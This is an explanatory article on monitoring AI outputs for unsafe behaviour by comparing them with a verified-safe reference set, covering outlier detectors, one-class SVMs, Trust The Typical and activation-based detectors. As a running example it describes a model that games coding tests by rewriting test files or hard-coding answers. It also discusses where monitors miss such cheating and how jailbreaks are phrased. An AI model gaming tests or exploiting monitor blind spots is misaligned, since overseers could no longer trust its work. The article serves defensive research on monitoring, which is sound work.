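# Detecting unsafe AI outputs by comparison with a clean reference set

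## What detection against a clean reference set means

Developers of large language models often run a monitor, a second system that checks the model's outputs and flags unsafe ones, such as instructions for making a weapon, a false claim that a command succeeded, or a program altered to pass its tests without doing its job. Developers usually train a monitor on labelled examples of safe and unsafe behaviour. Sometimes they have no unsafe examples, or only examples of failures that somebody has already noticed. They may still have plenty of outputs they know to be safe, and can build a detector by measuring how much each new output differs from those.

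An *output* is one piece of text or code that a model returns. A *transcript* is the full record of a session, which consists of the user's messages and the model's reasoning, tool calls (commands to other software) and outputs. A detector can score either, and what follows about outputs also applies to transcripts. The *target model* is the model whose outputs the detector scores. The *reference set* is a set of outputs that someone has verified as safe. The *pool* is the batch of unlabelled outputs that need checking, with safe and unsafe ones mixed in unknown proportion. Its *safe share*, π, is the fraction that is safe, so the unsafe share is 1 − π.

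### Where verified-safe examples come from

Blanchard, Lee and Scott worked out much of the statistics of this problem in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (2010), and they suggest getting the clean sample from an expert or a controlled experiment. For a language model, the expert is a reviewer who reads transcripts. A controlled experiment could be a coding environment where the model can neither read nor edit the tests, which makes one kind of cheating impossible. Collecting safe examples is often easier than finding unsafe ones because normal cases are more frequent, as *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) points out. That advantage shrinks as unsafe behaviour becomes more common. If 40% of transcripts are bad, a reviewer has to read about 500 to collect 300 good ones.

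Automatic checks take less work. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, had one model write replies with varying degrees of harmful intent and a second model score the actual harm, then used the scores to split the conversations into safe and unsafe. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, collected about 206,000 safe examples from general instruction-following data and the safe portions of existing benchmarks, so their set includes any labelling errors in those portions.

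The easiest reference examples to collect are from traffic that an existing monitor has already accepted. This traffic is plentiful and looks like real use, but every kind of unsafe output that the monitor misses enters the reference set as safe. These wrongly admitted examples are called *contamination*. A reference set is also clean only of the problems it was checked for, so transcripts that a reviewer has cleared of test cheating may still contain insecure code.

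### Labels, a pool alone, or a reference set

With labelled examples of both safe and unsafe outputs, a supervised classifier is the natural choice. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote rules describing permitted and restricted content, had a language model generate harmless and harmful text from those rules, and trained classifiers on that text plus harmless text from outside contractors. They tested the guarded model on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) held out of training. It refused over 95% of them, compared with 14% without the classifiers, and refusals on real user traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points. They could train classifiers this way because they could describe the harm in advance, in this case information about chemical weapons.

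Feng and colleagues tested a guard model without that foreknowledge. A guard model is a language model with a classifier attached that estimates how likely a conversation is to be unsafe. They built theirs on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, kept seven kinds of failure out of its training data, and set the threshold so that it flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. It caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations of the familiar kind and 38.8% on average across the seven unfamiliar kinds. That rate varied widely, from 82.7% where the assistant tried to control the user to 0.6% where it lied about missing or failed tools and zero for insecure code. Every tool call in the training data had succeeded and was labelled "safe", and Feng and colleagues think the guard model generalised from this to all tool calls. Commercial guard models train on far more kinds of failure, so 38.8% does not estimate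 their performance. They are still likely to do worse on unfamiliar kinds of failure than on familiar ones, though the size of the drop will vary.

Someone with no labels can still fit an outlier detector to the pool. The algorithm finds the regions where most outputs lie and flags any output outside them. This works only if unsafe outputs are rare, an assumption that *A Taxonomy Framework for Unsupervised Outlier Detection Techniques for Multi-Type Data Sets* describes as universally accepted in the field. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) formalizes this by modeling the data as a mixture (1 − ε)P_in + εP_out, where P_in is the distribution of normal cases, P_out is the distribution of outliers, and ε, the share of outliers, is below one half. The task is to give the outliers the highest scores.

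In practice, the standard algorithms run into trouble well below the ceiling of one half, because they look for outliers in thinly populated regions. scikit-learn's *Novelty and Outlier Detection*, the guide to a widely used Python library, states that outliers in this setting cannot form a dense cluster. Unsafe outputs may well form one, since a model that has found a trick that works can keep repeating it.

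With a separate reference set, unsafe outputs do not have to be rare to be detected, because the pool being checked no longer defines what is normal. They can even form a dense cluster, provided it lies where the reference set has few examples. Blanchard and colleagues state that they do not assume novelties are rare. In AI safety, Erik describes the same arrangement in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, which proposes flagging outputs that a model produces for unusual internal reasons. The detector's builder has trusted inputs, on which the model's behaviour is assumed to be normal, and perhaps some untrusted inputs without labels. Erik notes that with labels, this would be ordinary supervised learning. One of his examples is an AI that tampers with measurements so that a bad result looks good.

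### A pool in which 40% of transcripts cheat

Suppose a developer has a pool of 1,000 coding transcripts, and no one knows that the model cheated in 400 of them. In 380 it rewrote the test file so the tests pass whatever the program does. In the other 20 it wrote the expected answers straight into the program.

The developer first tries a common outlier detector, the local outlier factor, on the pool itself. For each transcript, the algorithm finds the nearest neighbours, typically 20, and divides their average density by the transcript's own. A ratio near 1 means that the transcript's surroundings are about as crowded as its neighbours', and a high ratio means that it is isolated. The 380 transcripts with rewritten tests resemble one another, so the 20 nearest neighbours of almost any of them also have rewritten tests. Their ratios are therefore near 1, and the detector doesn't flag them.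 The 50 highest scores will probably belong to honest but unusual transcripts, such as a job in an obscure programming language or a session that broke off halfway. A neighbourhood of more than 380 would bring honest transcripts into the comparison, but the developer would need to know roughly how much cheating there is to choose that number. The scikit-learn documentation describes 10% outliers as a high proportion that already calls for a larger neighbourhood.

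Then the developer obtains 300 verified transcripts of similar tasks, none with cheating, and fits the same algorithm to those alone. The nearest neighbours of a transcript with rewritten tests are now all honest transcripts, which are much closer to one another than to it, so the ratio is large for all 380. The ratio would be just as large if 40 or 900 transcripts in the pool contained cheating.

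Honest sessions sometimes edit a test file for good reasons. Suppose 3% do, which is 9 of the 300 verified transcripts and 18 of the 600 honest transcripts in the pool. Edits to test files then occur in 3% of the reference set and in 398 of the pool's 1,000 transcripts, or about 40%. Without the reference set, we would have no 3% baseline to compare with the 40%.

### Measuring a detector, and what an alarm is worth

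That count can serve as a crude detector that flags every transcript that edits a test file. Its *detection rate*, the share of unsafe outputs that it flags, is 380 out of 400, or 95%. Many papers call this recall or the true positive rate, but the second name could be confusing here because "positive" refers to the safe examples in one of the methods below. The *false-alarm rate*, the share of safe outputs that the detector flags, is 18 out of 600, or 3%. *Precision*, the share of flagged outputs that are unsafe, is 380 out of 398, or about 95.5%.

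Most detectors give each output a score, and someone picks a threshold above which outputs are flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the probability that a random unsafe output scores as more suspicious than a random safe one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If three unsafe outputs score 3, 5 and 7 and four safe ones score 1, 2, 4 and 6, the unsafe output has the higher score in 9 of the 12 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

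A good AUROC can hide poor performance at the thresholds operators would use. On Meta's Llama 3 8B, the best detector that Chen and colleagues fitted to safe data reached an AUROC of 0.937, not far below the 0.972 of a classifier trained with unsafe labels. But at a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector caught only 45.7% of unsafe cases, while the classifier caught 90.5%. On another model, Ministral 8B, a method with an AUROC of 0.914 caught 67.5% of unsafe cases at the same false-alarm rate. A one-class support vector machine, a classical method that draws a boundary around the safe examples, caught 69.4% despite its lower AUROC of 0.829.

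A developer can estimate the false-alarm rate from safe outputs alone, by holding some back from the reference set and measuring what fraction the detector flags. Measuring the detection rate requires unsafe examples, which the developer lacks. A published detection rate therefore describes the unsafe outputs the researchers had and may not hold for others.

None of these measures except precision depends on how common unsafe outputs are. With detection rate D and false-alarm rate F,

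precision = (1 − π)D / [(1 − π)D + πF].

The table works this out for a detector with a 70% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, applied to 100,000 outputs.

| Unsafe share (1 − π) | Unsafe outputs flagged | Safe outputs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 70 | 4,995 | 1.4% |
| 1% | 700 | 4,950 | 12.4% |
| 10% | 7,000 | 4,500 | 60.9% |
| 40% | 28,000 | 3,000 | 90.3% |

The same detector's alarms are therefore nearly trustworthy on the cheating pool and nearly worthless on ordinary traffic in which 1 output in 1,000 is unsafe. On that traffic, reviewers would read about 72 flagged outputs for each unsafe one they found, compared with 1,000 if they read at random. That may be worth the money if the harm is grave enough. But for half of the alarms to be genuine, with detection still at 70%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.07%. A reference set lets the detector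 work even when unsafe outputs are common, but it doesn't reduce the work that false alarms create when unsafe outputs are rare.

### Three families of method

*One-class models* are fitted only to the safe examples in the reference set and score each new output by how badly it matches them. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to prompts, flagging those that deviate strongly from safe text, with no harmful examples in training. *Positive-unlabelled (PU) learning* trains a classifier on the safe examples and the unlabelled pool. *Comparison with a trusted model* measures outputs against the outputs or probabilities of another model, usually a weaker one, that the developer believes to be safe.

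Access to the pool can matter a good deal. Blanchard and colleagues observe that a single unsafe output that closely resembles safe ones will pass as safe, but many such outputs make the pool denser at that spot than safe outputs alone would, and a method that has access to the pool can detect the excess. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tests its detectors with only trusted data, a setting it calls "online", and with the unlabelled test data as well, which it calls "offline". However, Bagirov, Ivanov and Shpilman (2022) found in *Improving State-of-the-Art in One-Class Classification by Leveraging Unlabeled Data* that PU methods, which use the pool, can do worse than one-class models when the pool contains few unsafe cases or unrepresentative ones.

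All three families assume that unsafe outputs differ measurably from the reference set in the features the detector uses. This assumption can fail. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* gives the example of a dog whose fur resembles a cat's, which may be closer to that cat, pixel by pixel, than many cats are to one another. The 20 transcripts with answers written into the program pose the same difficulty, because on the surface they are short, tidy programs that pass their tests. A larger reference set would not necessarily help. In their theory, Chen and colleagues distinguish how accurately a detector estimates the shape of the safe data from whether that shape separates safe outputs from unsafe ones at all. More safe examples improve the estimate, but whether the shape separates the two also depends on what the unsafe outputs look like.

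## One-class models fitted on the text of safe outputs

A one-class model can compare a text with the reference set only after an *encoder* has converted the text to numbers. An encoder is a neural network that reads a text and returns a vector of fixed length, the text's *embedding*. Developers train it to give nearby vectors to texts with similar meanings. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a small encoder used in most of the tests below, returns 1,024 numbers whether the text is a sentence or a page.

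Closeness between two embeddings is usually measured by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Many detectors rescale every embedding to length 1. The squared straight-line distance between two embeddings is then 2(1 − cosine similarity), so ranking neighbours by distance or by cosine similarity gives the same order. Two texts with a similarity of 0.95 are about 0.32 apart, and two with a similarity of 0 are about 1.41 apart.

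An embedding preserves the topic and phrasing of a text better than its small details. A transcript in which the model fixes a bug shares most of its words with one in which the model edits the test to hide that bug, so their embeddings may well be close together. If the encoder drops the difference between them, no scorer that uses the embeddings can recover it.

### Mahalanobis distance

The simplest scorer takes the mean μ of the reference embeddings and measures how far a new one lies from it. Straight-line distance treats every direction alike, although safe examples vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this with the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together:

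d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Suppose a developer describes each coding transcript by two numbers, the count of commands the model ran and the length of its final report, both measured in standard deviations from the average. Each has variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9 because longer jobs get longer reports. One new transcript is at (2, 2), a long job with a long report. Another is at (1, −1), with more commands than average but a shorter report. The second is nearer the mean in straight-line distance, at 1.41 against 2.83. With this Σ, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a point (a, b) is (a² − 1.8ab + b²)/0.19. This is 0.8/0.19 = 4.21 at (2, 2), for a distance of 2.05, and 3.8/0.19 = 20 at (1, −1), for a distance of 4.47.

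The transcript at (1, −1) is therefore more than twice as anomalous, because it breaks the pattern that long jobs get long reports. The score is the same whether the model left something out of its report or was just terse.

With real embeddings, the covariance matrix is much harder to estimate. In 1,024 dimensions it has 524,800 distinct entries, and with 1,024 reference examples or fewer it has no inverse, so the developer has to simplify it or reduce the number of dimensions. Even with a large reference set, the examples used in the fit have smaller distances on average than fresh safe ones. If the embeddings followed a Gaussian distribution and the developer fitted Σ to 10,000 of them, the squared distance would average about 1,024 for the examples used in the fit and about 1,141 for fresh safe ones, a gap of more than two standard deviations. The developer should therefore compare new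 outputs with safe examples held out of the fit.

In high dimensions, almost no safe text lies near the mean. Ganguly and colleagues embedded 10,000 instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions with answers, and found that their distances from the mean clustered tightly around one value. They compare the shape to a hollow sphere. An output exactly at the mean would be unlike any safe example but would still get the lowest possible Mahalanobis score.

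Their results for Mahalanobis distance on text are inconsistent. In a demonstration with 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, it reached an AUROC of 0.944, against 0.733 for straight-line distance. In their benchmark comparison, it reached only 0.62 to 0.73 on six sets of toxic text and 0.22 to 0.54 on six sets of harmful instructions. An AUROC of 0.22 means that the safe instruction was rated more suspicious than the harmful one in 78% of pairs, which is much worse than chance. This is probably because the harmful instructions are short and plainly worded, which puts them near the middle of the reference set, while the safe ones cover every subject people ask about.

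### Distance to the nearest safe examples

Mahalanobis distance also assumes that the safe examples form a single cluster. Suppose the reference set mixes Python code with business letters, and the examples form two clusters, one around 0 and one around 10 on some scale. A new output at 5 is at the mean and gets a score of 0, although no safe example is near it. Nearest-neighbour scoring avoids this by using the distance from the new output to its k-th closest reference example, which here is about 5.

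With k = 1, a single odd example in the reference set is enough to make everything near it look normal, while k = 10 requires ten nearby examples. The local outlier factor from the coding example refines this method.

In the same benchmark comparison, nearest-neighbour scoring had AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.84 on toxic text and 0.22 to 0.67 on harmful instructions. Chen and colleagues note that anomaly detectors without labels are known to do poorly on high-dimensional embeddings. Their detector uses a model's internal activations instead of its text.

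### The one-class support vector machine

A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around the safe examples. *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution* (Schölkopf et al., 2001) fits a function that is positive inside a region and negative outside it. The aim in an earlier technical report of the same title, by Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues, is to find a simple region that a new point from the same source will fall outside with probability at most ν, a number between 0 and 1 that the user picks.

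The method needs a *kernel*, a function that measures how similar two examples are. A common choice is exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), which is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart, faster for larger γ. Using a kernel amounts to mapping each example x to a point φ(x) in a larger space and drawing a flat boundary there. For l reference examples, the objective, which *Generalizing, Decoding, and Optimizing Support Vector Machine Classification* (2018) sets out in its plain version without a kernel, is to

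minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/νl) Σ tⱼ, subject to ⟨w, φ(xⱼ)⟩ ≥ ρ − tⱼ and tⱼ ≥ 0.

Here w sets the direction of the boundary and ρ its offset, and an example is inside if ⟨w, φ(x)⟩ is at least ρ. The terms in w and ρ tighten the boundary around the data. The slack tⱼ is the amount by which reference example j falls short of the boundary, and the last term penalizes it. When ν is small, the penalty is large and the boundary expands to include almost every reference example. As ν increases, the penalty weakens and the region shrinks to where the examples are dense.

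The solution is a weighted sum of similarities to the reference examples:

f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) − ρ, with 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1/(νl) and Σ αᵢ = 1.

The detector flags x if f(x) is negative. Every reference example outside the boundary has the maximum weight, 1/(νl), and the weights add up to 1, so at most νl examples can be outside. At least νl examples must have nonzero weight, because fewer could not add up to 1. With 300 verified transcripts and ν = 0.05, the maximum weight is 1/15, so at most 15 transcripts fall outside the boundary and at least 15 help define it. At ν = 1, every transcript has weight 1/300, and the score is the average similarity to the whole reference set minus a constant.

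This bound holds for the reference examples, but a larger share of new safe outputs can fall outside the boundary, for instance when γ is so high that the region splits into small pieces around individual examples.

### How Trust The Typical scores a text

Ganguly and colleagues presented *Trust The Typical* (T3) at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. T3 first describes each text by its position among its neighbours, then fits a one-class model to those descriptions, rather than applying any of these scorers directly to the embeddings.

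The main reference set holds about 40,000 safe texts from public collections of instructions. The body of the paper lists Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant as sources, and the appendix adds Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which includes offensive conversations. Three encoders, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2, each turn every text into a unit-length embedding.

For each encoder, T3 draws a ball round every reference example that reaches to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other reference examples. It also draws a ball round every text in the batch to be checked, reaching to that text's k-th nearest neighbour in the batch. With m reference examples, it then computes four features for each new text:

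- *Precision* is 1 if the text lies in at least one reference example's ball, and 0 otherwise.
- *Density* is the number of reference examples' balls that contain the text, divided by km.
- *Recall* is the share of reference examples that lie in the text's own ball.
- *Coverage* is 1 if at least one reference example lies in the text's own ball, and 0 otherwise.

These features are unrelated to the precision and recall of a detector.

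A one-dimensional example with k = 1 shows how the features behave. Suppose the reference examples are at 0, 1 and 3, so their balls have radii 1, 1 and 2, and the batch contains texts at 1.5, 9 and 10. The text at 1.5 lies in the balls around 1 and 3, so its precision is 1 and its density is 2/3. Its nearest neighbour in the batch is 7.5 away, so its own ball has radius 7.5 and contains all three reference examples, which makes its recall and coverage 1. The text at 9 lies in no reference example's ball, and its own ball has radius 1 and contains no reference examples, so all four features are 0.

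Removing the text at 10 from the batch makes the text at 1.5 the nearest neighbour of the text at 9. The ball around the text at 9 then grows to a radius of 7.5 and includes the reference example at 3. That text's recall rises to 1/3 and its coverage to 1, although neither the text nor the reference set has changed.

T3 computes four features with each of three encoders, giving 12 numbers per text. To learn what these numbers look like for safe text, it splits the reference set in half and compares the halves, since otherwise each example would count as its own neighbour. It then fits either a one-class SVM or a Gaussian mixture, which describes the data as a sum of up to 64 bell-shaped clusters. A new text is suspicious if its 12 numbers are improbable under the fitted model.

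T3 therefore trains on safe examples alone but uses the pool when it scores, because recall and coverage depend on the other outputs in the pool. When Ganguly and colleagues kept only precision and density, AUROC on four benchmarks was between 0.949 and 0.967, compared with at least 0.997 with all four features. Their toxicity benchmarks put up to 10,000 harmful texts in a test, and the balls around similar texts shrink, like those of the pair at 9 and 10. In ordinary traffic, a lone unsafe output among thousands of safe ones has no similar texts nearby to shrink its ball, so it may be harder for T3 to detect.

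### What the theorem on expected values guarantees

Ganguly and colleagues prove results about the expected values of the four features when the batch and the reference set come from the same distribution. For a batch of n texts, expected recall is k/n. A single reference example and the n − 1 other texts in the batch all come from the same distribution, so when these n are ranked by distance from a given batch text, the reference example is equally likely to hold any rank. Its chance of being among the k nearest is therefore k/n. The same argument with the roles of the batch and the reference set exchanged gives an expected density of 1/m. Expected coverage is at most 1 − (1 − k/n)ᵐ, and expected precision approaches 1 as the reference set grows.

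These are averages over safe texts. They can't be used to derive a false-alarm rate because they don't show how widely individual texts vary around the average. Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem provides no thresholds, which is why they also fit a model.

Results for unsafe texts exist only under particular conditions. If a share α of the unsafe texts lies where safe text never occurs, average precision tends to 1 − α. With α = 0.3, the limit is 0.7, and the other 70% of unsafe texts look just like safe ones on this feature.

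Safe and unsafe texts may also cover the same region in different proportions. Average coverage then tends to 1 − E[exp(−λk r(y))], where λ is m/n, r(y) is the density of safe text at y divided by the density of unsafe text there, and E is the average over the unsafe texts. With λk = 1, average coverage is 1 − e⁻¹, or 63%, if the two distributions are the same, because r is then 1 everywhere. It falls to 59% if half of the unsafe texts lie where r = 0.5 and half where r = 1.5. That gap is easy to detect over thousands of texts. But coverage of a single text is either 0 or 1, and the difference between a 59% and a 63% chance of a 1 barely helps to tell whether that text is unsafe.

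So the theorem gives stronger support for T3's ability to detect an unusual batch than for its classification of a single output. The proofs also compare the reference set with a batch drawn from one other distribution, while a real pool is a mixture in which safe outputs dilute the difference. They apply to any difference between the distributions, so a batch of harmless emails would shift the averages in the same way.

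### Results by benchmark

In the table, the safe test items are always held-out instructions from the same collections as the reference set. Only the harmful items change.

| Benchmark | Harmful items | AUROC, Gaussian mixture | AUROC, one-class SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | Social-media posts | 0.989 | 0.994 |
| Davidson | Tweets | 0.987 | 0.991 |
| HatEval | Tweets | 0.981 | 0.990 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | Openings of sentences from the web | 0.928 | 0.968 |
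| CivilComments | Reader comments | 0.925 | 0.968 |
| HASOC | Social-media posts | 0.920 | 0.963 |
| AdvBench | Harmful instructions | 0.968 | 0.958 |
| JailbreakBench | Harmful instructions | 0.759 | 0.862 |
| HarmBench | Harmful instructions | 0.758 | 0.810 |
| MaliciousInstruct | Harmful instructions | 0.828 | 0.759 |
| BeaverTails | Harmful questions and instructions | 0.728 | 0.608 |
| XSTest | Harmful questions and instructions | 0.679 | 0.580 |

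T3 does far better than plain Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour scoring on nearly all of these sets. It also needs few examples, reaching an AUROC of around 0.9 with 1,000 safe texts. Its advantage over classifiers trained on labelled harm is less consistent. PolyGuard, for example, did worse than T3 on all the posts and comments, but it beat T3's one-class SVM on HarmBench, MaliciousInstruct, BeaverTails and XSTest. Larger encoders didn't help. The one-class SVM's AUROC on OffensEval fell from 0.994 to 0.891 with a 4-billion-parameter encoder and to 0.901 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

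### Format and topic as an explanation

An insulting tweet differs from a safe instruction in format as well as content. A detector that only distinguished social-media posts from instructions would get a near-perfect AUROC on OffensEval, but it would flag harmless tweets just as often as insulting ones.

If format and topic explain part of the high scores, AUROC should fall when the harmful items are instructions too, and it does. The one-class SVM averages 0.98 on the six sets of posts, comments and web text and 0.76 on the six sets of questions and instructions. But the scores could also drop because a polite request for help with a crime is harder to recognise than a slur. Google's Perspective API, which rates comments for toxicity without comparing them with safe instructions, drops almost as far on the same sets, from 0.95 to 0.75. PolyGuard doesn't drop, averaging 0.81 and 0.83. The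 fall in T3's scores is therefore consistent with the format explanation but doesn't prove it.

The one-class SVM reached 0.958 on AdvBench, an apparent exception because AdvBench items are instructions. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.27 and nearest-neighbour distance 0.42, so the prompts aren't far from safe instructions by ordinary distance measures. T3 probably detects them through recall and coverage. Many AdvBench prompts are near-copies of one another, which would give them small balls with no safe example inside. If so, T3 is detecting repetition. That is useful against a model that repeats one trick, but T3 might miss a single request of the same kind.

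The results across languages and subjects are also ambiguous. The one-class SVM's AUROC was between 0.977 and 0.982 on harmful prompts in 14 languages, 0.995 on policy violations in code and 0.998 on those in human resources. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that harmful content has a consistent geometric signature whatever the language. However, they used one set of safe prompts for all the languages, and general instructions as the safe items for code and human resources. A detector that flagged everything unlike the reference set would do equally well. They did not measure how often the detector flags harmless tweets, harmless Turkish prompts or harmless questions about code. Their test on WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts with harm labels, even rewards sensitivity to style, because it counts every prompt written in the manner of an attack as harmful, including those labelled harmless.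 The one-class SVM's AUROC was 0.888 on the human-labelled part of that collection.

Other kinds of detector raise false alarms because of format. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) examines classifiers that look for prompt injections, which are instructions planted in the material an AI agent reads. It reports that one of them, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of harmless web pages and 1.2% of harmless emails, but 30.1% of the harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo, a test environment for agents, and 66.9% of those in another, τ-bench, where the outputs are in the data format JSON. The flagged outputs contained no instructions. These classifiers are not one-class models, so the rates don't carry over to T3, but they show that a detector with a low false-alarm rate on ordinary prose can have a high one on other formats.

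### The over-refusal test on OR-Bench

The best evidence that T3 detects more than format comes from OR-Bench, a benchmark of safe prompts that sound dangerous, with a separate set of toxic prompts. Ganguly and colleagues replaced the 40,000 instructions in the reference set with 3,500 of OR-Bench's safe prompts, then scored 1,500 other safe prompts and 600 toxic ones. Both groups consist of prompts on alarming subjects, so a model can't identify the toxic ones just because they are instructions or mention a weapon. The Gaussian mixture reached an AUROC of 0.911 and the one-class SVM reached 0.934, about the same as the 0.931 of DuoGuard, a classifier trained on labelled harm.

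The reported error for T3 is 22.2% with the Gaussian mixture and 25.2% with the one-class SVM. The paper defines this error as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of the toxic ones, but the figures are probably the share of toxic prompts missed when it flags 5% of the safe ones. To four decimal places they are 0.2217 and 0.2517, which match 133 and 151 out of the 600 toxic prompts but no whole number out of the 1,500 safe ones. On this reading, T3 caught 78% and 75% of the toxic prompts at a 5% false-alarm rate, which is still a good result for a detector trained on none. Llama Guard 3, another classifier trained on labelled harm, would have missed 14.8%.

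Some cues may remain, since the toxic prompts could be blunter than the safe ones. Success on OR-Bench also required a reference set drawn from the same kind of prompt, so the result doesn't measure how often T3 would flag these alarming but safe prompts with the general instructions as its reference set.

To give the detector more information about harm, Ganguly and colleagues had a language model write a short safety analysis of each prompt and put it before the prompt in the text they embedded. This lowered the one-class SVM's AUROC on OR-Bench from 0.934 to 0.858. They think the added safety labels moved borderline safe prompts closer to the harmful ones.

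A smaller test used HILL, a jailbreak method that rewrites harmful requests as a student's questions. With 1,250 safe prompts from Dolly as the reference set, T3 reached an AUROC of 0.98, and its error figure of 4.35% corresponds to 2 of the 46 HILL prompts. This is encouraging because HILL was designed to make prompts look innocent, but the prompts also share a recognisable phrasing. Testing T3 on harmless student questions phrased the same way would show whether it detected the harm or the phrasing.

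### Prompts, found text and model outputs

Almost all of these tests score online text or prompts rather than model outputs. OffensEval, Davidson, HatEval, HASOC and CivilComments contain text that people posted online, and RealToxicityPrompts contains fragments of web pages. AdvBench, HarmBench, OR-Bench, HILL and the remaining sets in the table contain prompts. Ganguly and colleagues ran T3 on text while a model was generating it, checking about every 20 words, but that experiment measured speed. T3 added 1.5% to the running time for 500 prompts and 6% for 5,000.

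The paper's only accuracy test on outputs used HH-RLHF, in which people compared two replies to the same conversation and chose the better one. The chosen replies served as the safe reference and the rejected ones as unsafe. AUROC was about 0.5 for T3 and for every other method tested, including classifiers trained on labelled harm. The paper attributes this to the data, because the chosen replies also contain a lot of profanity and the two replies in a pair had a cosine similarity above 0.95.

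HH-RLHF is a hard and noisy test, because a rejected reply may be dull or unhelpful rather than unsafe. But it holds topic and format constant, and honest and dishonest attempts at the same coding task would be similarly matched. In the pool of coding transcripts, a one-class model fitted on text embeddings might detect the 380 sessions with rewritten tests if the embeddings reflect the edits to the test file. It would probably miss the 20 programs with hard-coded answers.

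## One-class models fitted on a model's internal activations

A detector that uses only an output's text has no information about how the target model produced it. The 20 programs with hard-coded answers look like legitimate solutions, but the model's internal activations may have been different when it wrote them than when it writes legitimate ones. Anyone with the model's weights can record its activations and fit a one-class model to them instead of to text embeddings.

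### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it. The numbers in the vector after a given layer are the token's *activations* at that layer. Llama 3 8B has 4,096 of them per token at each layer. Layers also bring in information from earlier tokens, so the activations at the last token of a response can reflect the whole response and the prompt before it.

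A single activation seldom has a clear meaning. Chen and colleagues start from the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and the activation vector for a text is a weighted sum of a few such directions. There can be more concepts than activations, because the directions don't have to be exactly at right angles. In a plane, for example, only two directions can be at right angles, but three can lie 120° apart. If only one concept is present at a time, the vector's direction still shows which one it is.

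A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that approximately recovers these directions. Its encoder converts an activation vector a into a longer vector of *features*, z = ReLU(Wa + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Its decoder D converts z back into an approximation of a. Training minimises

‖a − D(z)‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|.

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises feature values above 0, so that only a few features stay active for each text. Chen and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 features for each model they tested. On Llama 3 8B, a response activated 66 of them on average. The training data contained only safe responses, so a concept that appears only in unsafe outputs may have no feature of its own.

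### Why distances say little in thousands of dimensions

Suppose a response has d independent activations, each Gaussian with variance 1. The squared distance between two safe responses then averages 2d, with a standard deviation of √(8d). The standard deviation is therefore √(2/d) times the average, which is 45% for 10 activations and 2.2% for 4,096. With 4,096 activations, a response's nearest neighbour is almost as far away as its farthest.

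A difference in a few activations is also hard to detect when the distance is measured over many. If an unsafe response is 5 standard deviations from the mean in one activation and ordinary in all the others, that activation adds 25 to the response's squared distance from the mean. Over 4,096 activations, the squared distance of safe responses has a standard deviation of about 91, so an extra 25 is barely noticeable. Over 50 activations that include the unusual one, the standard deviation is 10, so an extra 25 is much easier to detect.

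Real activations are far from independent, which makes the problem easier. Chen and colleagues counted how many principal components (uncorrelated directions of variation) account for 90% of the variance in the SAE features. For Llama 3 8B, they needed 72 components across all safe responses. When they grouped similar responses into clusters and used only the 400 features most often active in each cluster, they needed a median of 22. They call this pattern *local sparsity* because similar responses share a small set of active features.

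They also prove, with an artificial example, that dropping features can greatly improve a detector. One feature separates safe from unsafe perfectly, and D other features carry weak random noise unrelated to safety. A detector that uses only the informative feature has an AUROC of 1. If it uses all the features, its AUROC falls towards 0.5 as D grows, and their formulas give about 0.66 for D = 10,000. In this example the informative feature is active in every response and the noise features rarely are, so a developer can find it by keeping the feature that is active most often. In real unsafe outputs, the informative features may not be the most frequently active ones.

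### FREQMASK-KM

The simpler of the two detectors that Chen and colleagues propose, FREQMASK-KM, applies that rule. Fitting it takes three steps:

1. Record the activations at the last token of each safe response, at one chosen layer, and convert them to SAE features.
2. Group the feature vectors with K-means, an algorithm that alternates between assigning each vector to the nearest of K centres and moving each centre to the mean of its members. K was between 50 and 200, depending on the model.
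3. Count how often each feature is active across all the safe responses and keep the k most frequent. This choice of features is the *mask*, and k was between 25 and 400.

To score a new response, the detector finds the nearest cluster centre μ using all the features, then adds up the differences from that centre on the kept features alone:

s(z) = Σ |zⱼ − μⱼ|, summed over the kept features j.

Suppose an SAE has four features, and the safe responses form two clusters with centres at (4, 0, 2, 0.1) and (0, 5, 1, 0.1). The fourth feature is rarely active, so a mask with k = 3 drops it. A new response at (3, 0, 6, 3) has a squared distance of 25.4 from the first centre and 67.4 from the second, so it is assigned to the first cluster. Its score is the sum of its absolute differences from that centre on the three remaining features, 1 + 0 + 4 = 5. A more ordinary response at (4.5, 0, 2.5, 0)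 scores 1.

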